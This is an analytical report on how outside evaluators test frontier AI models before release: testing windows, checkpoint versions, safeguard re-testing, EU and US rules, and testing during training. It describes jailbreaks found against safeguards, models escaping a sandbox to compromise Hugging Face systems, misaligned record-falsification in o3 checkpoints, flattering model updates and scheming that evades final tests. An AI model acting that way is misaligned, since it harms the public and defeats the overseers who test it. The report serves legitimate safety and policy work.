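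An evaluator can learn more by giving both copies the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Suppose the older copy solves 40 of 100 tasks, and the newer copy solves those 40 plus ten more. If the copies were equally good, all ten differences would favour the same copy only about once in 500 tests. But if the newer copy solves 20 tasks that the older one fails and fails ten that the older one solves, the totals are still 40 and 50, and the difference is not statistically significant. Readers cannot tell these two cases apart if the developer publishes only the totals.

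A quick repeat of the tests can catch a large change, but it is weak evidence that nothing changed. If each of 200 tasks takes ten hours and 100 attempts run at once, testing both versions takes 40 hours, not counting the time to read transcripts or repair tasks. That leaves an evaluator with three working days little time for anything else.

### Longer windows and older copies

If the launch date is fixed, a longer testing window has to start earlier, possibly before the weights are final. Suppose a developer freezes the weights ten days before launch. An evaluator with ten days can test the release checkpoint throughout, but one with 28 days has to start 18 days before the freeze. If it tests only the first copy it receives, its results won't reflect the last 18 days of training.

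How much the difference matters depends on what the developer does between testing and release. Anthropic was still adding safety training to Opus 4 very late. If other developers work the same way, an early copy is a poor guide to how the released model will behave, but a better guide to what it can do. That would be a reason to measure capabilities first and leave tests of behaviour until the weights are frozen.

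An evaluator could also divide the window, spending the first 18 days learning how the model fails, building a scaffold and finding faults in its tasks, then using the last ten to repeat the most important tests on the frozen weights. Most of the early work would still be useful, because a good scaffold for one checkpoint will usually suit the next. The plan fails if the frozen weights arrive late or have a fault. The final checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may have had a fault when METR tested it.

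The developer could instead freeze the weights earlier and postpone the launch, which would give the evaluator a long window with the model that will be released. Apollo calls the delay the biggest practical objection to testing before release, since every day spent on the final or near-final checkpoint holds up the product. Charnock and colleagues also list disrupted release schedules as a drawback of longer evaluations, along with the staff time needed to support them.

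Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to the same version after the developer has replaced it, so that others can repeat the tests. An evaluator who always switches to the newest version gets more accurate results about the product but can no longer reproduce earlier ones. The developer can avoid this by keeping the old version available alongside the new one, though it must then run both.

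Older copies can also reveal harmful tendencies that the released model does not show. Apollo argues that a model may develop such a tendency midway through training and stop showing it before the end, either because the training removed it or because the model learned to hide it. In the record-falsification scenario, the deployed o3 took misaligned actions in 0.7% of attempts, compared with 95.2% for the earlier checkpoint. An evaluator who tested only the deployed model might reasonably have moved on, unaware of a drop whose cause was worth investigating.

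## Safeguards changed after outside testing

A developer can also change the safeguards around a model's weights, before or after launch. New weights take further training, but a company can tighten a filter or restrict an account within a day. An outside test of these safeguards therefore goes out of date sooner than a test of the model's abilities.

### Why safeguards need their own test

GPT-5.5 has several layers of cyber safeguards. Besides trained refusals and action against accounts, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to find conversations about cybersecurity and a second model to judge each response and block the dangerous ones. If one layer fails, another may still prevent harm. In biology tests, experts who kept trying got harmful answers from GPT-5.5 itself, but a classifier caught the serious cases. Testers who have only the model, without the filters, can't tell whether the product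 is safe.

Some safeguards can't be completed until the model has been trained. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced detectors that read the model's internal activity as it writes and pause the answer if it looks likely to be harmful. Activity patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes the detectors separately for each one. Late changes to the weights could presumably make the detectors less accurate, which is a reason to finish tuning them last.

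Safeguards also differ between products and customers. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have the new detectors, but the cheapest, Luna, does not. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised actions, except on one programming interface. On another, it can't automatically pause some conversations.

Results differ even more between customers. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code demonstrating that an attacker could use a flaw. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for verified defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI applies stricter than standard safeguards to accounts it considers risky. A test of Astra's safeguards is hard to interpret unless the tester specifies the customer and the interface.

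### Testing with and without safeguards

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI two versions, a representative launch checkpoint and one that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI's experts used the launch checkpoint and switched to the other when they got a refusal. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it doesn't show how often the public would get the same help. UK AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated network attack has the same limit. Testing only the public version can make a model seem less capable than it is. For example, a tester who saw Astra's 2.4% might conclude that the model was bad at writing exploits.

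Testing both ways can separate the two questions, as one of OpenAI's own experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI spent computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks:

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No blocking, no jailbreak | 83.6% |
| No blocking, with the jailbreak | 83.0% |
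| Safeguards on, before further fixes | 10.0% |
| Safeguards on, after further fixes | 0% |

The first two rows are nearly equal, so the jailbreak barely weakened the model. Nearly all of the fall to 10% must have come from the safeguards. The 0% applies only to this attack and doesn't show how well the repaired safeguards would work against a different one.

### GPT-5.5: six hours and an unverified fix

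OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as highly capable in cybersecurity, so the case for releasing it publicly depended heavily on its safeguards. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently.

Before launch, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. It also worked in longer sessions where the model acted over many steps.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. The updated version that UK AISI received had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify whether the final set-up worked. OpenAI launched the model and said it remained committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards.

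OpenAI doesn't explain what the problem was or how many days before launch it was found. Supplying a corrected version might have taken an afternoon or required postponing the release.

OpenAI also ran separate external red-teaming campaigns against the cyber safeguards, and reports that the final launch configuration blocked "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns". This is compatible with UK AISI's failure to verify the fix, but doesn't make up for it. OpenAI describes UK AISI's work under a different heading, so "these campaigns" most likely excludes the six-hour jailbreak. Even if it is included, blocking a known attack doesn't show that the same experts couldn't find another in a further six hours. The claim also depends on which jailbreaks OpenAI counted as verified and high-severity, and OpenAI gives no numbers.

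According to OpenAI, the external campaigns helped confirm that later configurations resisted previously observed attacks better than earlier ones. But OpenAI doesn't name the testers or say who checked the final configuration. The public record therefore shows a serious weakness found before launch and an attempted fix that no named outsider confirmed, though it contains no evidence that the fix failed.

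### Who checked the other fixes

Three other cases for comparison come from two posts published on the same day in September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) covers another, a model withdrawn three days after its release. All of these are the developers' own accounts.

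| System | Who found what | Time to fix | Outside check of the fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | CAISI: two security flaws, usable together in an attack that worked about half the time | One business day | None reported | OpenAI |
| Biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, May–August 2025 | UK AISI: more than a dozen vulnerability reports | No figure | UK AISI, in repeated rounds | OpenAI |
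| Filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI: a range of weaknesses, before and after release | No figure | Both institutes received later versions | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI: a universal jailbreak after six hours | Before launch, no figure | UK AISI could not verify it | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon researchers: a narrow jailbreak | At most 18 days | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | Anthropic |
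| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | UK AISI: universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | Before launch, no figure | Later rounds found new jailbreaks; none reported for the last fixes | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own searches: new jailbreaks that gave help with exploits | No figure | None reported; OpenAI was still testing the fixes | OpenAI |

The quickest repair was to ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the agent and later attacked the released version. It found flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, and learned otherwise only after further analysis. A team with only a few days to test might have stopped at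 that first conclusion.

The one-day fix is a poor guide to how long jailbreaks take to repair, because CAISI's attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, which Anthropic notes are generally easier to find and patch. A programmer can often identify the faulty line and show that the correction works, whereas fixing a jailbreak usually means retraining a classifier or changing a policy, then testing how the new version behaves.

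Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. On June 12 the government barred all foreign nationals from using the model, after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone.

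Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. The bypass got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that older and weaker models could do the same, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all releases across the industry. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so most of the public information about the dispute comes from Anthropic.

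Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on June 30. By then CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but it published none of CAISI's measurements. This is the clearest case in the table of an outsider checking a specific fix before the public got access to the model. It probably helped that Anthropic couldn't bring the model back until the government agreed, because a launch date normally leaves no such pause.

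A 99% block rate also leaves some room for a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The real risk is probably lower, because Anthropic expects the rare answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker would need, and a hundred blocked requests from one account are likely to attract attention.

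### How long a round takes

Safeguard testing is a cycle in which testers look for a way through, the developer reproduces and fixes what they report, and the testers attack the repaired version. Repeating the old attack can take minutes and shows whether the known vulnerability is fixed. Testers also look for variations that still work, to find out whether the developer fixed the cause or only the reported example, and this can take as long as the original search.

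In a hypothetical schedule with plausible lengths, testers need one day for each search, the developer needs two days for each repair, and each search after the first also re-tests the previous repair. In a window of ten working days, the testers can search on days 1, 4, 7 and 10 while the developer makes repairs in between, so outsiders check three repairs. A window of five working days allows two searches and one checked repair.

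In either window, if testers find a problem in their last search, the developer can fix it, but nobody outside can check the fix before launch. A developer that ends the cycle on a fixed date will often ship a configuration that no outsider has tested. It can avoid this by continuing until testers find nothing, but then the launch date depends on what the testers find.

UK AISI and OpenAI completed several rounds of safeguard testing on GPT-5.6, and UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Four private organisations also tested the safeguards from June 3, about five weeks before the general launch on July 9, and OpenAI states that it mitigated all their findings in time. Those five weeks were more time than METR had with GPT-5,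 and outside testers were still finding weaknesses.

These results are the best evidence that fixes need to be re-tested. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI got through again in the next round. If testing had stopped after one round, OpenAI could have truthfully announced that it had fixed every reported jailbreak, and readers might have thought the safeguards were sound. A fix can also fail because the product isn't set up to use it. In 2025, UK AISI found mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its products, separate from any weakness in the filters. Testing the finished product is the surest way to notice such mistakes.

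*Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. At that point, OpenAI was still running a new wave of attacks on the safeguards. The system card reports that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer gave useful results, that new searches found others, and that OpenAI had added mitigations and was still testing them. The card's account of safeguard testing does not mention UK AISI, which tested other aspects of the model.

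Four private organisations also tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The apparent improvement over GPT-5.6 may partly reflect a change in those criteria. An attack on GPT-5.6 initially counted if it produced prohibited content on several examples, while for Astra, OpenAI also considered how far the attack preserved the model's ability to do the task. The newer standard is closer to what matters in a real attack, though it could exclude jailbreaks that worked but left the model less capable. The card doesn't give a count of those.

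SecureBio's results are easier to compare because it gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same kind of biology requests with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for Sol. SecureBio says it tested "a safeguard configuration", which may not be the one that shipped.

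### What six hours means

The time UK AISI took to find failures is hard to translate into a risk from the public. With GPT-5.6, its experts could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and immediately see how the filters had classified each attempt. In the 2025 work, OpenAI also switched off account bans for them. OpenAI notes that real attackers have none of these advantages, and that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for them to reach.

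That is a fair objection to reading "six hours" as the time a criminal would need, but a weaker one to the test itself. There are many attackers, and they have as long as the model stays on sale, so giving a few experts extra information is a way to make up for a short testing window. The figures are more useful for comparing models, if the testers have similar access each time. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of harmful request. It has also found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

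### Updates that help and updates that loosen

Safeguards are easy to change, so a developer can repair them after launch without training a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up round-the-clock teams to deal with reported jailbreaks. Unchangeable safeguards would be easier to certify, but they would remain vulnerable to the first good attack published.

OpenAI repeatedly updated its biological safeguards while UK AISI tested them. Testing began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI built special configurations for the testers in response to their findings. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that the company would probably have banned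 a real attacker during the attempt.

CAISI and UK AISI also tested several versions of the filters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models, on set-ups ranging from unprotected to fully protected. They were in touch with Anthropic daily during critical phases. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic rebuilt its safeguard architecture to address the whole class of weakness. A developer is unlikely to attempt a rebuild like that in the last week before a launch.

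Updates can also weaken protection. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flags more harmless coding requests than the old one, and the company plans to refine it to reduce these errors. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and plans to keep adjusting them. Users have good reason to want these changes, since much of the work the filters interrupt is done by defenders. But each adjustment moves the product away from the configuration that outsiders tested. If OpenAI relaxes a filter in November, a clean result from August may overstate the protection, even though the model's name and weights are the same.

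## What laws, codes and company policies say about timing and versions

Few rules address how long outsiders should have with a model or which version they should test. The most detailed come from the European Union, whose AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The Act does not set a testing period. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security provisions of a voluntary code that offers companies one way to comply.

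### The European code: 20 business days

The drafters assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of an EU policy newsletter, counted 29 signatories to the whole Code in February 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. TechInformed reported that Meta had refused to sign, that xAI had accepted only the safety chapter, and that no Chinese company was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

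Signatories promise evaluators enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The time needed depends on the risk and on how new the method is. For example, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. A company that allowed ten days for a familiar automated test could argue that its case was an exception.

The passage covers evaluation teams in general, including the company's own staff. The next appendix refers back to it and commits signatories to giving independent external evaluators adequate time on the same terms.

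The 20 days also include preparation and analysis, so the evaluator may have access to the model for less time. An evaluator that spent a week building tests, ten business days running them and a week reading transcripts would have had 20 business days under the Code, but access to the model for only ten of them. This reading is generous to developers, since preparation without the model can't reveal how it fails, but the wording allows it.

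### Which version, and when outsiders aren't needed

The Code does not require outsiders to test the release checkpoint. It uses the word "model" for all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. Under the Code, evaluation teams should get the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model.

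Under the Code, companies deciding whether a risk is acceptable must include a safety margin for improvements in the model after the assessment, weak elicitation, and safeguards being bypassed. A developer can therefore rely on tests of an earlier checkpoint if the margin covers what changed afterwards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and the developer estimates it.

Under the Code, a company can do without outside evaluators if it looks for them early and still can't find qualified ones, but it then has to count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty in its decision. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Such a call followed by an evaluation of 20 business days takes eight weeks, so the company has to start looking well before the model is finished.

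A company can also skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have completed the full assessment. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also not know of any difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would increase the risk. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk.

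A model that is clearly better at hacking than every earlier model can't use this exemption for cyber risk, though a cheaper model might. Claude Sonnet 5 would be a borderline case because its capabilities are modest but its alignment risk is raised. Whether it qualifies could depend on which reference model the company picked.

Under this exemption, a company can use a quick benchmark run to help decide whether a model needs a slow evaluation. This is reasonable for capabilities, where a low score on a decent benchmark is informative. It is less reasonable for tendencies, because the company has to consider only the differences it knows about or has reasonable grounds to suspect, and outside testing is one way it would learn of others.

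### What the Code requires after an update

A company that deliberately changes a model on the market must consider whether the change materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Further post-training, new tools and extra computing power at the time of use can all have this effect. If the change does undermine the case materially, the company must finish a new full assessment before it releases the changed version, but it may reuse any part of the earlier assessment that still applies.

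The table applies these provisions to the kinds of change described in earlier sections. The two rows on filters are an interpretation, because the Code's list of examples doesn't mention filters.

| Change to a model already on the market | What a signatory has to do |
|---|---|
| Post-training that materially changes abilities or tendencies | Finish a full assessment before releasing the changed version |
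| New tools or more computing power, with a material effect | The same |
| Small retraining with no material effect | Nothing at once, but include it in the next six-monthly report |
| Stricter filter | Probably nothing at once |
| Looser filter | Finish a full assessment first, if the change undermines the company's case |
| Serious incident that undermines the company's case | Update its report within a reasonable time |

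The six-monthly report applies to a company's most capable models and requires a fresh assessment, which catches small changes that add up. A company doesn't have to produce the report if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe. A developer that replaces its best model every couple of months, as Anthropic did in the second half of 2026, may seldom reach the six-month mark with any of them.

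Rules like these would be hard to apply to OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which came before the Code and made the model more flattering to users. OpenAI released the update without recognising how much it had changed the model's behaviour. A duty to reassess before release depends on the developer expecting a material change, so it might not have applied until users complained.

Signatories also have to tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, what access and resources outside evaluators received. This could give the AI Office many of the testing times missing from the public record, but the public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The full report is due by the time of release, but the AI Office can let a company deliver it up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim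 version first. The interim version has to cover how outside evaluators influenced the decision to release, but not how long they had.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The duties had already applied for a year. The EU postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but kept the date for general-purpose models.

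According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters its 'substantive enforcement' stage"), the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require access to do so, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million and that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

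A three-day window would probably not lead to a fine by itself. The 20 days are an example in a voluntary code, and a company could reply that three days suited the risk and the method. The figure still matters because the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) states that, for signatories, the Commission will focus on monitoring whether they follow the Code. An official can ask a company to explain why its window was shorter than 20 days.

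*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before the office's enforcement powers took effect. In a statement accompanying an online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led its drafting had called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit. They pointed to UK AISI, which recruited leading technical experts although it has no regulation to enforce. A small team can read reports and ask questions, but it would struggle to run its own four-week evaluation of every frontier release.

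### AEF-1 and the American order

AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, also uses 20 business days. According to the passage Chen quotes, at least that many "are often necessary" to get through the stages of an evaluation when the system is "substantially novel". Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, which has no legal force, as a set of "minimum operating conditions".

The Code ties its 20 days to the risk and the method, while AEF-1 ties its 20 days to how new the system is. A familiar test on a much stronger model might therefore need less time under the Code's wording but the full period under AEF-1's. In practice the two will often lead to the same result, because a model that is too strong for existing tests also needs new methods. Neither text makes 20 days a strict minimum.

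In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks developers to give the government's own agencies early access to models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability, and a model that meets the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

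Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed the testing framework by its deadline in early August and had begun discussing next steps. Companies can decline to take part. Because the benchmark and the threshold are classified, the public may never see a model's result. Outsiders also don't know which models the request covers, so they can't tell whether a company that launched without the 30 days ignored the request or never received one.

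Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the longest period under the American order is about as long as the shortest one the Code treats as normal. The American period also ends earlier, at the release to partners. If it had applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have ended on June 26, 13 days before OpenAI's general launch. Ending at the partner release suits a test meant to protect the first users, but it also means that the government would often receive an unfinished version.

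The order gives the director of the National Security Agency the power to set the standards and decide which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists criticises this because nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, and acknowledges that this would take extra time and resources but considers that manageable. Unless the assessors worked alongside the agencies, their work would use up part of the 30 days or extend the period.

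### Company policies and California's law

Company policies have mostly dealt with when to run a new evaluation, and several have used growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with the gains from better training methods, as the trigger. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run one at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

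OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since revised those documents. OpenAI's April 2025 version replaced the doubling rule with a more general test, which covered new frontier models, smaller updates with an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and changes in how OpenAI offers a model that mean the earlier safety reports no longer apply.

A numerical trigger is easy to check, but it misses some changes that have caused problems. The missing dataset in Claude Opus 4's safety training and the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users both changed model behavior without a large increase in compute. A general criterion can cover such changes, but only if the developer notices them.

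These triggers also don't determine who runs the evaluation or how long it lasts. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, described third-party assessment as something companies implement "where appropriate" to complement their internal teams' work. OpenAI's practice on versions has varied even between neighbouring models, such as o1 and o3-mini.

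California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also describe how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum testing period and doesn't require outsiders to test the version that ships, so a developer could comply by reporting that nobody outside the company had tested the model.

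### How practice compares

METR's four weeks with GPT-5 appear to comply with the Code, although they began on the day it came out. Published windows since then have been shorter. METR had half the Code's figure with Claude Mythos 5.1, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Both models came out in September 2026, about a month after the AI Office gained its powers.

These figures don't prove that Anthropic or OpenAI broke the Code. The company decides which evaluators to count towards its obligations, so a company that gave one evaluator 20 business days for a given risk could give the others three. Preparation and analysis may also count towards the total. Another evaluator may have had four weeks with Astra that haven't been made public, and if so, the AI Office should know. The published figures do show that 20 business days has not become the usual length of publicly reported tests.

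### Arguments over a fixed minimum

Developers' main objection to a fixed period is delay. Anthropic released four generations of models in less than sixteen weeks in 2026. If it had frozen the weights of each one and then waited 20 business days, the waiting alone would have taken sixteen weeks.

The Code avoids much of this delay because it lets outsiders test a model that is still in training. The four weeks can overlap with the last stage of post-training, and the American government's 30 days can overlap with both of those periods. But a minimum period with no rule about versions gives developers a reason to hand over an earlier copy, so it could lengthen testing while widening the gap between the tested model and the released one. Requiring the most important tests to be repeated on the final weights would reduce that problem but add a short delay.

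A delay also harms a company less when its rivals face it too, because a company that waits alone may lose customers. The European rule only partly puts rivals in the same position, since the Act covers every provider that sells advanced models in the EU but the 20-day figure appears only in the Code. OpenAI's delay of several weeks to strengthen GPT-6 Astra's protections suggests that a leading company can withstand a delay of this length when it sees a reason for one.

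The staff time that outside testing takes is a smaller burden, and companies can reduce it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers and evaluators follow a common standard, so that they have less to negotiate each time, and that each company appoint one person to coordinate the work.

A second complaint is that a fixed testing period is unsuitable for small updates. Four weeks of outside testing for every minor release would use up evaluators' time on models that pose little new risk. Making a company wait four weeks to repair a safeguard that attackers have already bypassed would also be dangerous. The Code largely avoids these problems because it exempts models that are no riskier than existing ones and requires reassessment only when a change weakens the company's safety case, which a repair normally strengthens.

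Charnock and colleagues also propose matching the evaluator's access to the size of the change. For a minor update, evaluators might only send the model prompts and read its answers, while a large jump in ability would require deeper access and much more information. This would save effort, but somebody has to decide that an update is minor before anyone has tested it thoroughly, and at present the developer decides. An early outside check would make the decision more trustworthy, even if the check lasted only a day or two and only established whether a longer evaluation was necessary.

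Some worry that the minimum will become a maximum. Once a company can cite the 20-business-day minimum, it has little reason to offer 30 days, even for a model that needs more testing time. The number may also go out of date as models take on longer tasks. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. If the length of the tasks that models can handle kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years.

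Nearly every published window since July 2025 is shorter than 20 days, though, so a norm at that level would for now lengthen testing rather than limit it. A stated number also helps evaluators negotiate. An evaluator offered three working days, as UK AISI was with Claude Opus 4.6, can now ask why the developer has allowed less than a fifth of what its own code calls appropriate. The risk of a ceiling is greater with the American order, whose "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum.

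## Testing earlier, longer and after release

Most testing windows and rules are set relative to the public launch, but a company's staff can start using a model long before that to write code, run experiments or help train its successor. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) raised the concern that METR later repeated about GPT-5, that a model can do harm before launch. In it, METR agreed that tests before release can prevent many harms, but it also wanted companies to evaluate models earlier, forecast their abilities before training and tighten security throughout.

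Whether a test shortly before launch comes too late depends on the risk. It can still prevent most public misuse, because the public doesn't have the model yet, but it is too late to prevent harm that the model does by itself inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the examples of a model that sets up an unauthorised deployment of itself and one that tries to corrupt its successor.

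Delaying a model's public release gives outsiders more time to test it, but a company that keeps using the model in the meantime can use it to build the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post, warns against such delays unless the company also delays development and internal use. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months.

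### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, working together, had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. Citing this disclosure, Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the models got out through a previously unknown security flaw and then compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, reports that the incident happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

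Apollo argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the incident, because it happened much earlier in development. By the time outside evaluators usually get a model, the attack would have been over.

Starting earlier might not have been enough either. An evaluator who tests a checkpoint through an API can measure how well it hacks, but only in the evaluator's own sandbox. The escape also depended on how well OpenAI's sandbox and monitoring worked, which outsiders can't examine through an API. Four weeks with the right checkpoint could have shown that the model was capable of such an attack, which would have been a useful warning if OpenAI had acted on it.

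METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. With so much material to analyse, they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The incident also complicates the case for early testing, because it happened during a test. An outside evaluator who receives a model with strong hacking abilities months before its safety training is finished has to contain it too.

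### Tests during training

AISI has suggested testing a model when its risk is likely to have risen. During training, this could be when the model beats the previous best on general benchmarks. After release, major changes to the system would prompt testing, such as adding web search, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Outside developments would also prompt testing, since other people's research can help users get more out of an unchanged model.

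This approach uses a quick benchmark to decide when to start a slow evaluation, which saves effort. But a general benchmark can miss a gain in one specific ability. Anthropic's snapshots of Claude Opus 4 were strongest in different dangerous abilities, so a general score could trigger a hacking evaluation too late.

Apollo Research describes two ways to run tests on intermediate checkpoints. In the first, the evaluator sends the developer a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the transcripts. Apollo thinks developers should start piloting this approach right away. In the second, the evaluator accesses the checkpoints through an API and can follow up on anything surprising. Apollo considers the second approach strictly more useful.

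The fixed set takes little of the evaluator's time per checkpoint, but the evaluator has to trust the developer about which checkpoint it tested. The API version takes much more work per checkpoint. Both give the evaluator large amounts of the model's raw reasoning, which competitors could use to train their own models. Apollo's answer is to keep the analysis on machines the developer controls and limit how much data can leave them.

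Evaluators have begun to make such comparisons. In July 2026, Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints.

Testing many checkpoints also produces more false alarms. If a test wrongly signals a rise in bad behaviour 5% of the time, running it on ten checkpoints whose behaviour hasn't changed gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The evaluator can check an alarm by rerunning the test, but only if the developer still has that checkpoint and lets the evaluator use it again.

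### Reviewing the training run

Apollo also wants outsiders to examine how a developer trained the model. It argues that a scheming model would pass a final-checkpoint test only if it chose well when to scheme and its reasoning was too opaque for testers to predict what it would do in other situations. Otherwise, testers could find the problem in the finished model, so reviewing the training run is worthwhile only if scheming is easier to detect midway through training. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this but thinks it likely.

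Such a review could include two things besides tests of checkpoints:

- **Training data.** The evaluator examines the datasets, the reinforcement learning tasks, the graders and the records of the model's attempts. A test can show that a model cheats in the evaluator's scenarios, while the training records can show whether the developer's graders rewarded it for cheating.
- **The developer's decisions.** The developer logs each problem it noticed during training and what it did in response, such as fixing a grader, adding data or returning to an older checkpoint.

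The log matters because individually reasonable repairs can have a worse combined effect. Apollo argues that if a developer keeps responding to alarming reasoning by training the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning, this eventually becomes hard to tell apart from training the model directly to produce reasoning that looks good. Nobody yet knows how much of this correction is acceptable.

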